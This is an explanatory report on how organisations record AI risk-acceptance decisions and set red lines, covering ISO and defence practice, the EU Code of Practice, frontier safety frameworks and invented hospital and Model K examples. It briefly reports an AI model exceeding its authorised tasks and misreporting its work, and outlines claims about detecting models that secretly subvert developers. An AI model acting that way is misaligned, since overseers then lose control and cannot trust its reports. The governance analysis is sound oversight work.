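# Recording AI Risk-Acceptance Decisions and Setting Deployment Red Lines

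## What it means to accept a risk

Accepting a risk means that someone with authority decides to go ahead with an activity despite the remaining risk of harm. Every organisation that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes this decision, because no set of safeguards removes all risk. Some organisations record the decision, and some also declare red lines, which are limits they say they will not cross whatever the expected benefit.

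In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, after slowing the launch to add safety testing (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI refused the risk of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra but accepted the risk of releasing GPT-6 Astra, and it could not have released either model without taking a position on its risk.

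### The basic vocabulary

The water in a garden swimming pool is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. That definition comes from *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), the international standards bodies' advice to people who draft safety standards. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and here a child could drown. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, which the guide splits into three parts: exposure to the hazard (how often small children play near the pool), the hazardous event (a child falls in) and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm (an adult hears the splash). Risk combines likelihood and severity.

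A safeguard is anything that lowers either of them. ISO/IEC rank safer design first, then guards, then information for users. A shallower pool is therefore better than a fence, and a fence is better than a warning sign, because a shallow pool stays shallow, while people prop gates open and ignore signs. Someone will still leave the gate open one day, and the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk.

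ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A "safe" product therefore still carries risk, and ISO/IEC discourage the word, recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". Because tolerability depends on context and values, measurement alone cannot settle whether a residual risk is acceptable, and someone has to judge it.

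Another widely used definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. It appears in ISO's general vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints unchanged in *Risk Management* (2022). The objectives are the organisation's own, so a late product launch counts as a risk, and a manager can weigh it against the chance of injuring strangers. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the narrower definition from Guide 51 because it centres on harm to people. That seems the right choice for AI deployment, where the people who accept a residual risk are often not the ones who bear it.

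### Four responses to a risk, and one failure to respond

The pool owner reduces the risk if she builds a fence, and avoids it if she fills the pool in or never digs it. If she buys liability insurance, she transfers part of the risk. ISO calls this "sharing", which is more accurate because the insurer takes on the cost of a claim but a drowning stays as likely as before. Likewise, an AI developer that shifts liability to its customers by contract doesn't make the harm any less likely. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither lowers the harm.

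A pool owner accepts a risk when she knows that the gate may be open and fills the pool anyway. ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and the most important word is "informed". If she has never heard that a pool drain can trap a swimmer's hair, she hasn't accepted that risk, even though her pool looks the same from the street as that of an owner who knows about the danger and has decided to leave the drain as it is.

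According to ISO's vocabulary, residual risk can contain unidentified risk, so a manager who signs for "all residual risk" has made an informed decision only about the part that somebody described to her. With AI systems, the undescribed part may be large. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. ISO's partial remedy is to keep monitoring and reviewing risks after they are accepted.

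### The risk-management cycle

Two documents set out the standard procedure. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), a guideline for organisations of any kind, covers the whole process, and Guide 51 covers the part that concerns safety. Their terms differ a little, but the steps are much the same. An invented case shows how the steps work.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home on discharge. Before looking at any particular risk, the hospital sets its criteria, meaning the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. It decides that at most 1 letter in 100,000 may reach a patient with a serious omission, such as a missing drug allergy.

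1. **Identify.** Staff list what could go wrong, both in intended use and in what ISO/IEC call reasonably foreseeable misuse. A tired doctor who signs letters without reading them belongs on the list.
2. **Analyse.** In tests the model leaves out an allergy in 1 letter in 2,000. Doctors who review the drafts catch nine of every ten such errors, which leaves 1 in 20,000.
3. **Evaluate.** The hospital compares this figure with its criterion. The risk is five times too high.
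4. **Mitigate.** The hospital adds a program that compares each letter with the patient's allergy list and catches nine in ten of the errors that the doctors miss.
5. **Re-evaluate.** The estimate falls to 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate. The multiplication only works if the program is as good on the letters that the doctors miss as it is on the rest. If badly scanned records defeat both, the true figure is worse.
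6. **Decide.** At 50,000 letters a year, the hospital should expect one harmful letter about every four years. Someone with authority accepts that, or does not.

Acceptance usually comes at the end of this loop. In ISO 31000, it comes after the organisation has put a treatment in place (ISO's term for mitigation and the other responses) and checked that it works. If the remaining risk is not acceptable, the organisation repeats the loop. Acceptance can also come earlier. If the first estimate had been 1 in 200,000, the hospital could have accepted the risk at step 3 without adding any mitigation.

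Ziosi and colleagues treat acceptance and deployment as separate decisions. A developer that finds the risk acceptable still has to choose how to release the system, for example gradually or only to approved users. It may also deploy the system inside the company before releasing it. Researchers know much less about how developers make this decision, although the newest systems are often deployed internally first.

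A weakness of the cycle is that organisations can change their criteria to fit a result. ISO asks them to set the criteria at the start but also calls the criteria "dynamic" and open to amendment, which is reasonable because knowledge changes. But a hospital could also see a result of 1 in 20,000 and then move its limit to 1 in 10,000 so that the result passes. Someone reading the records could not tell this from an amendment based on new knowledge unless the hospital had written down the old limit and the date of the change.

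The hospital has so far assessed only one risk. The letters might also disclose private information or give a wrong dose, and each risk could pass its own test even if the total is more than anyone would knowingly accept. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' policies mostly deal with risks one at a time and leave the combined risk implicit. They consider it an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out the whole system.

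### What a record is for

A written record of the decision is useful first to the person making it. ISO says decision makers should know the nature and extent of the remaining risk, and analysts should tell them about the assumptions, exclusions and differences of opinion behind an estimate. It is harder for a medical director to sign "We expect one patient every four years to receive a letter that omits an allergy, assuming that our two checks fail independently" than "The risk is acceptable," but she then knows what she is agreeing to.

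The record also lets others hold her to account, since it shows who made the decision and what evidence was available that day. Regulators have begun to ask for this. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give their reasons for proceeding with deployment.

Finally, a record lets people learn from what happens next. Suppose two harmful letters go out in the hospital's first year. If the estimate of one every four years were right, the chance of two or more in a single year would be under 3 per cent (treating the errors as independent rare events), so the hospital has good reason to think the estimate was wrong. Without the written estimate, nobody could do this calculation, and the staff could only argue about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

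Records can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues show how this can happen with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and one that looks thorough may give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies. The same must be true of simpler records.

### Decision rules and red lines

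A decision rule sets out what will be decided for each possible finding before the findings are known. For example, the hospital might release the system if fewer than 1 letter in 100,000 is bad, use it only on wards where a pharmacist rereads each letter if the rate is between that and 1 in 20,000, and refuse it if the rate is higher. A decision rule can also take benefits into account. If exhausted doctors leave out allergies more often than the model does, the hospital may reasonably tolerate a higher error rate from the model than it otherwise would. ISO 31000 allows for this, and its list of possible treatments includes taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity.

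A red line rules out an option regardless of its benefits. For example, if the red line is "No letter leaves without a doctor's signature", the signature is required even if dropping it would save 2,000 hours of doctors' time a year. A rule that weighs benefits would count those hours in favour of dropping the signature, and a large enough saving would justify doing so.

Let B(a) be the benefit of an option *a* and H(a) its expected harm, in the same units. A weighing rule picks the option with the largest B(a) − H(a), so a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite harm. A red line rules out every option that meets the forbidden condition, however large B(a) is, before the remaining options are compared.

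Both approaches have drawbacks. Weighing risks against benefits requires numbers for both, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure, as is the case for much of AI. A red line requires no estimate of benefits, but a badly placed one rules out good options along with bad ones.

Many AI developers use capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, as a proxy for risk because capability is easier to measure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers, including Meta, use a threshold to trigger outcomes such as "do not release", while Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of thresholds, each of which brings stricter safeguards.

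It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer applied a red line or weighed risks against benefits. Explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, referred both to a "trade-off" and to a "bar" that the model did not quite meet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become less prone to give up on hard tasks, but that such gains were not enough. A red line would have led to this result, but so would a weighing rule that gave the failures heavy weight.

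### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do at each threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish such policies that September. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve policies published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds and nine with conditions for halting deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

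*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, contains both a decision rule and a red line. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to explain how it chose them. It will develop and deploy a model further only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

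That last clause is a firm red line on its own, but the companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether their own mitigations are adequate. A company that rates its safeguards highly enough will never reach the line. The commitments are also voluntary, and signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' policies and concludes that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent on the paper's scale, three times the current median.

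How well a document is rated does not show whether it has any effect. The main question is whether writing down risk decisions and red lines changes what organisations deploy, or only describes what they would have done anyway. The best evidence comes from cases where an organisation wanted to proceed but its own earlier rule forbade it, whether it then stopped, broke the rule or rewrote it. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra could be a case of a rule working, since Axios reports that it followed a finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" threshold. But a company alarmed by the same finding might have slowed down without a written threshold.

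## What a risk-acceptance record contains and who signs it

A risk-acceptance record should let someone who took no part in the decision work out what the organisation knew, what it decided and why. No single standard prescribes the record's contents, and the thirteen fields described here draw on practice in defence, information security and AI. The example of the hospital that wants a language model to draft its discharge letters illustrates the purpose of each field.

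### Describing the risk

The record starts with the version of the system and its permitted use. The hospital tested one version of the model on one kind of letter. If the supplier replaces that version, or a ward starts to draft prescriptions with it, the estimate of 1 bad letter in 200,000 no longer applies. If this field is blank, staff can easily assume the old signature covers the new use. A model can also become riskier without retraining. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the European Union's guide for developers of the most capable models, lists new tools and extra computing power during use among the changes that can call for a fresh assessment.

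The record next states the risk and who bears it. "Inaccurate output" could mean a misspelt surname or a missing penicillin allergy, and a director who thinks she is accepting misspelt surnames may have accepted missing allergies. An average can also hide the people most exposed. If all the errors fall on the 5 per cent of patients whose records arrive as scans, a rate of 1 in 200,000 across the hospital is 1 in 10,000 for those patients, ten times the hospital's limit.

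The record should state how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the hospital puts 20,000 test letters through the whole process and finds no serious omission. A rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. In this example, that is 1 in 6,700, fifteen times the limit. The hospital would need to test 300,000 letters without finding a serious omission to show directly that it meets its limit. If it relies instead on multiplying the failure rates of separate checks, the record should state this.

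AI developers often have less to go on. The Code lets them estimate risk in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and two people can sign under "moderate" with very different rates in mind. Tests may also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

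The record then lists the evidence and its gaps. If nobody tested letters about children and the record doesn't say so, readers will take the lack of reported errors in those letters as a good sign. Developers can also select flattering evidence, which is presumably why Samwald and colleagues ask for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The record should explain how the safeguards were tested. The hospital's estimate assumes that doctors catch nine in ten errors. If that figure comes from a trial in which the doctors knew that researchers were checking, tired doctors at three in the morning will probably catch fewer. The Code requires developers to describe the limitations of their safeguards and to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. This comparison shows how much depends on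 safeguards that might fail.

### Recording the choice

The hospital could instead have used a fixed template, tried the model on two wards or left doctors to write the letters themselves. If the record omits these alternatives, the signatory may never learn that a safer option would have cost little. She may also forget that refusing the model means accepting the doctors' own errors.

The record should include the expected benefit and who receives it. The hospital gains doctors' time, while patients bear the harm. That may be fair if the doctors spend the time with patients, but nobody can judge whether it is unless the record lists both groups.

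The record should also identify the rule the organisation applied, with its version and date, so that readers can tell whether someone changed the limit to fit the result. Under the Code, a developer that updates its framework must include a changelog with the date and reasons.

The record should state the decision in one sentence: accepted, refused, delayed, or accepted for a stated use. A vague phrase such as "proceed with appropriate caution" lets everyone present remember the decision they wanted. Each condition needs an owner and a date. If the hospital promises that a pharmacist will reread letters from the children's wards, someone must be responsible for putting a pharmacist on the rota by a set date.

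If a colleague objected, the record should give her reason and the answer she received. Otherwise, the signatory may believe that the experts agreed, and after an accident the organisation cannot find out who foresaw the problem or why they were overruled.

A signatory is a named person who can be asked to explain the decision later. Minutes that record only that "the group agreed" don't identify such a person.

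Finally, an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision stop a temporary permission from becoming permanent. Samwald and colleagues cover these events thoroughly. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and must update their report if one of those conditions occurs or if a serious incident or near miss undermines it. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing about the model has changed. This is weaker than an expiry date, because a developer that misses the update has broken a reporting duty, but its own permission to keep selling the model does not lapse.

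### Who should sign

The US Department of Defense requires more senior officials to sign for larger risks. Its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (in an edition that AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, dates to September 2023), combines the severity and probability of a mishap into four levels of risk. Under the 2015 version of a separate instruction, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but the executive in charge of a group of programmes must accept a serious one, and the top acquisition official of the military department or agency concerned must accept a high one. The responsible official must sign before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard, so a test flight also needs a signature.

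In this scheme, a potentially catastrophic mishap is a medium risk even if analysts rate it "improbable". A programme can get the risk below medium only by eliminating the hazard or making the possible harm less severe.

The standard, as quoted by AcqNotes, also requires a representative of the equipment's future users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If experience then shows that the risk is higher or lower than expected, someone must accept the revised risk. At the hospital, the nearest equivalent to the user representative might be a patients' representative, since patients bear most of the harm.

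Seniority helps because a senior official is responsible for many programmes, so a single launch matters less to her, and because she can overrule the manager who wants the signature. But a manager who wants to avoid seeking senior approval may be tempted to grade a serious risk as medium. The standard partly prevents this by requiring formal approval before a programme uses its own definitions of the grades. Grading still takes judgement, so the person who grades a risk should not benefit from a low grade.

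US federal agencies have a similar practice for computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, describes it in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). An authorising official, who is a senior manager, accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. *CA-6 Authorization*, a reprint of the matching security requirement, requires this official to authorise the system before it starts operating and the agency to update the authorisation at a set frequency.

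An authorisation traditionally ends on a fixed date. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* explains that an agency can instead have the official review the risk at set intervals and confirm each time that it remains acceptable. If everyone forgets a review, the system probably keeps running, whereas a permission with a fixed end date lapses even if everyone forgets the date. The fixed date therefore seems the safer default for AI systems that change every few months.

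Agencies also have to deal with changes between reviews. According to ATO Pathways, a provider selling cloud services to the US government describes in advance which types of change would affect the risk, and the authorising side approves that list.

The Pentagon's scheme lets a programme manager accept medium and low risks alone. For severe AI risks, the person who wants the launch should not be the only one who signs. A head of product whose bonus depends on a launch can honestly misjudge it, because she sees the benefits every day, the harm would fall on strangers, and much of the evidence is ambiguous.

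A risk officer outside the project can also err, because she knows the system less well and may refuse too much if she gets the blame for accidents but little credit for launches. Requiring two signatures can balance these weaknesses. The head of product signs because she has to carry out the conditions, the risk officer signs to confirm that the evidence supports the estimate, and either can stop the launch.

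Samwald and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement. Heads of research or product own the risks their work creates, but the executive who monitors those risks "must not also be responsible" for research or product. A board committee oversees the process, and an audit function checks it. However, the Code does not specify who makes the final decision, so a company could adopt all of this and still leave risk acceptance to its head of product.

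### How AI developers record acceptance

Commitment 4 of the Code sets out the rules for accepting risk. For each main risk, a developer defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its own model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then applies them with a safety margin, because the model may improve after testing, testers may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The developer can proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. The requirement to judge overall risk is important because many developers leave combined risk implicit.

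The developer reports the result in a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A section called "Reasons for proceeding" contains a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The required contents do not include rejected alternatives, expected benefits or internal dissent.

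The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full version up to 15 business days later, provided that it immediately submits its reasons for proceeding.

OpenAI splits the record into two reports, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. The Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections and how the company verified them. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and recommends approval, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows leaders to reject the group's advice and has a committee of the board oversee their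 decisions. This separates assessment from decision, but the executives who decide have a strong interest in launching.

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Under it, the company documents why it finds a risk acceptable and when that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI also uses its older Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An accident that killed 500 people would count only under the newer framework, so a record has to name the framework it applies.

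Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for EU compliance and OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance in California. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue, but a risk-acceptance record also needs to name a person who can explain the decision.

OpenAI is now working towards safety cases as well. A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives a real example of such a breakdown. Apollo Research, an outside group, is to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer, and it will examine four claims:

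- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it in internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Listing the claims shows how they depend on each other. If the fourth is false, the third loses much of its support, because some attempts would have gone unnoticed.

A safety case can fill in the record's evidence and safeguards fields better than any other format, but it is an argument, so someone still has to accept the risk for a stated use and period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*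 notes that the paper's guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI's own employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Internal use therefore gets its own decision, which it needs because a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. Before releasing a frontier model more widely, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a "system card".

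Who approves each stage is less clear. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group reviews every one. The teams that supply the evidence may also be changing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. OpenAI is preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

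Anthropic used capability and safeguards reports before OpenAI did. Its 2024 policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the policy, jointly decide whether to proceed. If they chose to proceed, they had to send the report, along with feedback from inside and outside the company, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The feedback partly serves as a dissent field, because the board and the trust receive any objections with the report.

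In February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its policy around Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Each report describes what its models can do, how those abilities could lead to harm and which safeguards are in place, and assesses the overall risk. A periodic report should give a better view of combined risk than a separate file on each model. But it is less closely tied to any one launch, so explaining why a model was released on a particular day may require another document.

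Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case and releases the model only if the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The company also requires this review for large-scale internal use when a model could greatly speed up AI research. Google has named several councils that may take part, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A council brings in more expertise than a single officer, but outsiders cannot tell which person accepted the risk.

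### Organisations that deploy other people's systems

A hospital that buys a model cannot repeat most of the developer's tests, but it knows who its patients are, who checks the letters and how busy the wards get at night. Its risk-acceptance record should focus on these facts and treat the supplier's claims as incomplete evidence.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. It also recommends that they document the residual risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users. Patients who only receive the letters are arguably neither, so a hospital that followed the wording closely could leave out the people most at risk.

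ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI also from 2023, comes closer to requiring a signature. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept the risks that remain. An auditor can certify an organisation against the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether any particular system is safe enough.

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to suppliers and some users of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Once Article 9 applies, suppliers will have to reduce risks until they judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 27 will require an assessment before first use from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They will have to describe how and how often they will use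 the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a public authority of the results. The assessment covers affected people well, but an organisation can complete it without explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use and complete an impact assessment. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment includes expected benefits, costs, likely effects, an independent review and acceptance of the risk.

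An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by determining in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB. A waiver needs the same fields as any other risk-acceptance record, because the agency is accepting the risk of going ahead without knowing what the missing test would have found. The memorandum also makes the officers who can waive safeguards responsible for promoting AI adoption.

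### A hypothetical record

The record below is invented. A developer has built a model that finds security flaws in software, which helps both people who repair flaws and people who exploit them. The developer defines a "severe incident" as an attack that shuts down a hospital or public utility for more than a day.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and permitted use | Model K, version 2.1, for finding flaws in software that the user owns or has permission to test |
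| Risk and people affected | An attacker uses the model to cause a severe incident; patients and utility customers bear the harm |
| Estimate and uncertainty | Vetted users only: 0.002 added severe incidents a year, or 0.006 with a threefold margin |
| Evidence and gaps | Internal and outside tests; nobody has tested an attacker who works on one target for months |
| Safeguards and tests | Identity checks and monitoring; testers applied under false names and tried to misuse the accounts they obtained |
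| Alternatives rejected | General release; release to government agencies only; no release |
| Benefit and recipients | Vetted organisations repair flaws sooner, which protects their customers; the developer earns fees |
| Rule applied | Release policy, version 4: the estimate with its margin must stay below 0.01 a year |
| Decision | General release refused, because the estimate with its margin exceeds the limit; release to vetted users accepted |
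| Conditions | The head of security reviews flagged accounts every week; no access through resellers |
| Dissent | Head of testing: criminals will take over vetted accounts more often than the estimate assumes. Reply: the margin allows for a threefold error, and any takeover reopens the decision |
| Signatories | Chief risk officer and head of product, 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry and reopening | Lapses on 1 June 2027; reopens earlier if an outsider takes over a vetted account or if the model gains a new tool |

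An estimate of 0.002 added incidents a year means one in 500 years, or a chance of about 1 in 1,000 during the six months of the permission. That rate is too low to check by waiting for incidents. The head of testing's dissent is easier to check, because if criminals take over three accounts by March, the signatories will have good reason to think the dissent was right. They will have to reconsider after the first takeover.

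### Candour and legal liability

The developer's lawyers might object to nearly every line of that record. After an accident, a plaintiff could show a jury that the company had expected a certain number of severe incidents and that its head of testing had disagreed with the launch. Staff who foresee this will write less or write more blandly, which will make the record much less useful.

The worry is realistic. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Written doubts about a launch could be evidence for a claim about culture.

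Not writing a risk down carries legal risk too. Emails and witnesses can reveal that people knew about a danger even if the official record doesn't mention it, and a company without records will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. But this may not reassure the manager who has to sign the record.

One response is to protect people who dissent. For Samwald and colleagues, the signs of a healthy risk culture include people openly challenging decisions and companies not retaliating against staff who take information about risks to the authorities. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree. Such rules protect an employee who speaks up, but her memo could still be used in court, so the company still has a motive to discourage her from writing it.

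Another option is to publish a redacted version. The Code lets developers remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards, but developers could misuse this exception to hide embarrassing findings. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, guard against this. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain to readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

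Confidential filing with a regulator looks more promising than either. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and EU law protects its confidentiality. Samwald and colleagues state that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A regulator can also ask about a vague passage, unlike a member of the public reading a summary. A court could still order the company to produce its own copy, so confidential filing reduces the incentive to soften the wording but does not remove it.

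A fixed form also makes objections harder to omit. A manager writing a free-form memo can leave out an objection without stating anything false, but if the form has a field for dissent, she must either report the objection or sign a statement that there was none.

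## Rules that turn a risk estimate into a decision

The developer of Model K, the hypothetical flaw-finding model, accepted an estimated risk of 0.002 additional severe incidents a year because its policy allowed anything below 0.01 after a safety margin. A developer with a different rule could agree with the estimate and still decide not to release the model.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions, sorts regulators' criteria into three basic kinds. Some regulators cap the risk that any one person may face, some compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, and some require state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. None of these works everywhere. A cap can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A state-of-the-art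 rule would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. The rules available to AI developers mostly use the same criteria and have similar faults.

### Weighing expected benefit against expected harm

Suppose a general release of Model K would cause 0.08 severe incidents a year by helping attackers and prevent 0.1 by helping defenders repair flaws first. On balance it would prevent 0.02 incidents a year, so a developer that weighs benefits against harms would release it. This rule is attractive because it counts the people who would be hurt if the developer withheld the model.

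But if defenders prevent only 0.07 incidents, the rule leads to the opposite decision, and probably no one could estimate the benefit to within 30 per cent. The rule also does not account for who gains and who loses, and its simple form leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence.

Benefits and harms are often measured in different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators dealt with this. They used company revenue to measure the benefit of aviation, worked out how much benefit it delivers for each death it risks, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because many possible benefits, such as scientific advances, may never show up in a company's accounts.

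Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, argue that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, a category in which they include severe harm to public safety or human rights. For lesser risks, they want regulators to give guidance on how to weigh harms against benefits. The difficulty then lies in deciding where to set the threshold for intolerable risk.

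### Fixed limits

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as "less than one severe incident in 100 years". Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to adjust it to suit its risk estimate. Measuring different dangers in the same unit also lets the company treat them consistently, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one.

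When the limit is fixed, pressure to approve a deployment falls on the risk estimate instead. A team that cannot change the 0.01 limit can still argue that there are fewer attackers than the analysts think. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors.

Older industries have used numerical limits for decades:

| Regulator | Limit | What it covers |
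|---|---|---|
| HSE | 1 in 1,000 a year | Death of an individual worker |
| HSE | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of a member of the public on whom others impose the risk |
| HSE | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Guideline below which an individual's risk of death is "broadly acceptable" |
| HSE | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour | Each failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft |

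The aviation figure comes from FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers that also explains how regulators arrived at the number. When British officials certified Concorde, they started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. Checking that all possible system failures together stayed below this rate proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft that only just met this limit for all 100 conditions would have a total risk of one in 10 million per flight hour, a hundred times the limit for a single condition.

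A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA with a low probability estimate alone. It must also show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe, and if experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to get the design approved. An AI developer that adopted only the number would leave out the engineering rules, which are more important.

The British limits on individual risk rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 agricultural workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A risk estimate can also leave out what people object to. Averaged over the whole population, the annual risk of dying from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

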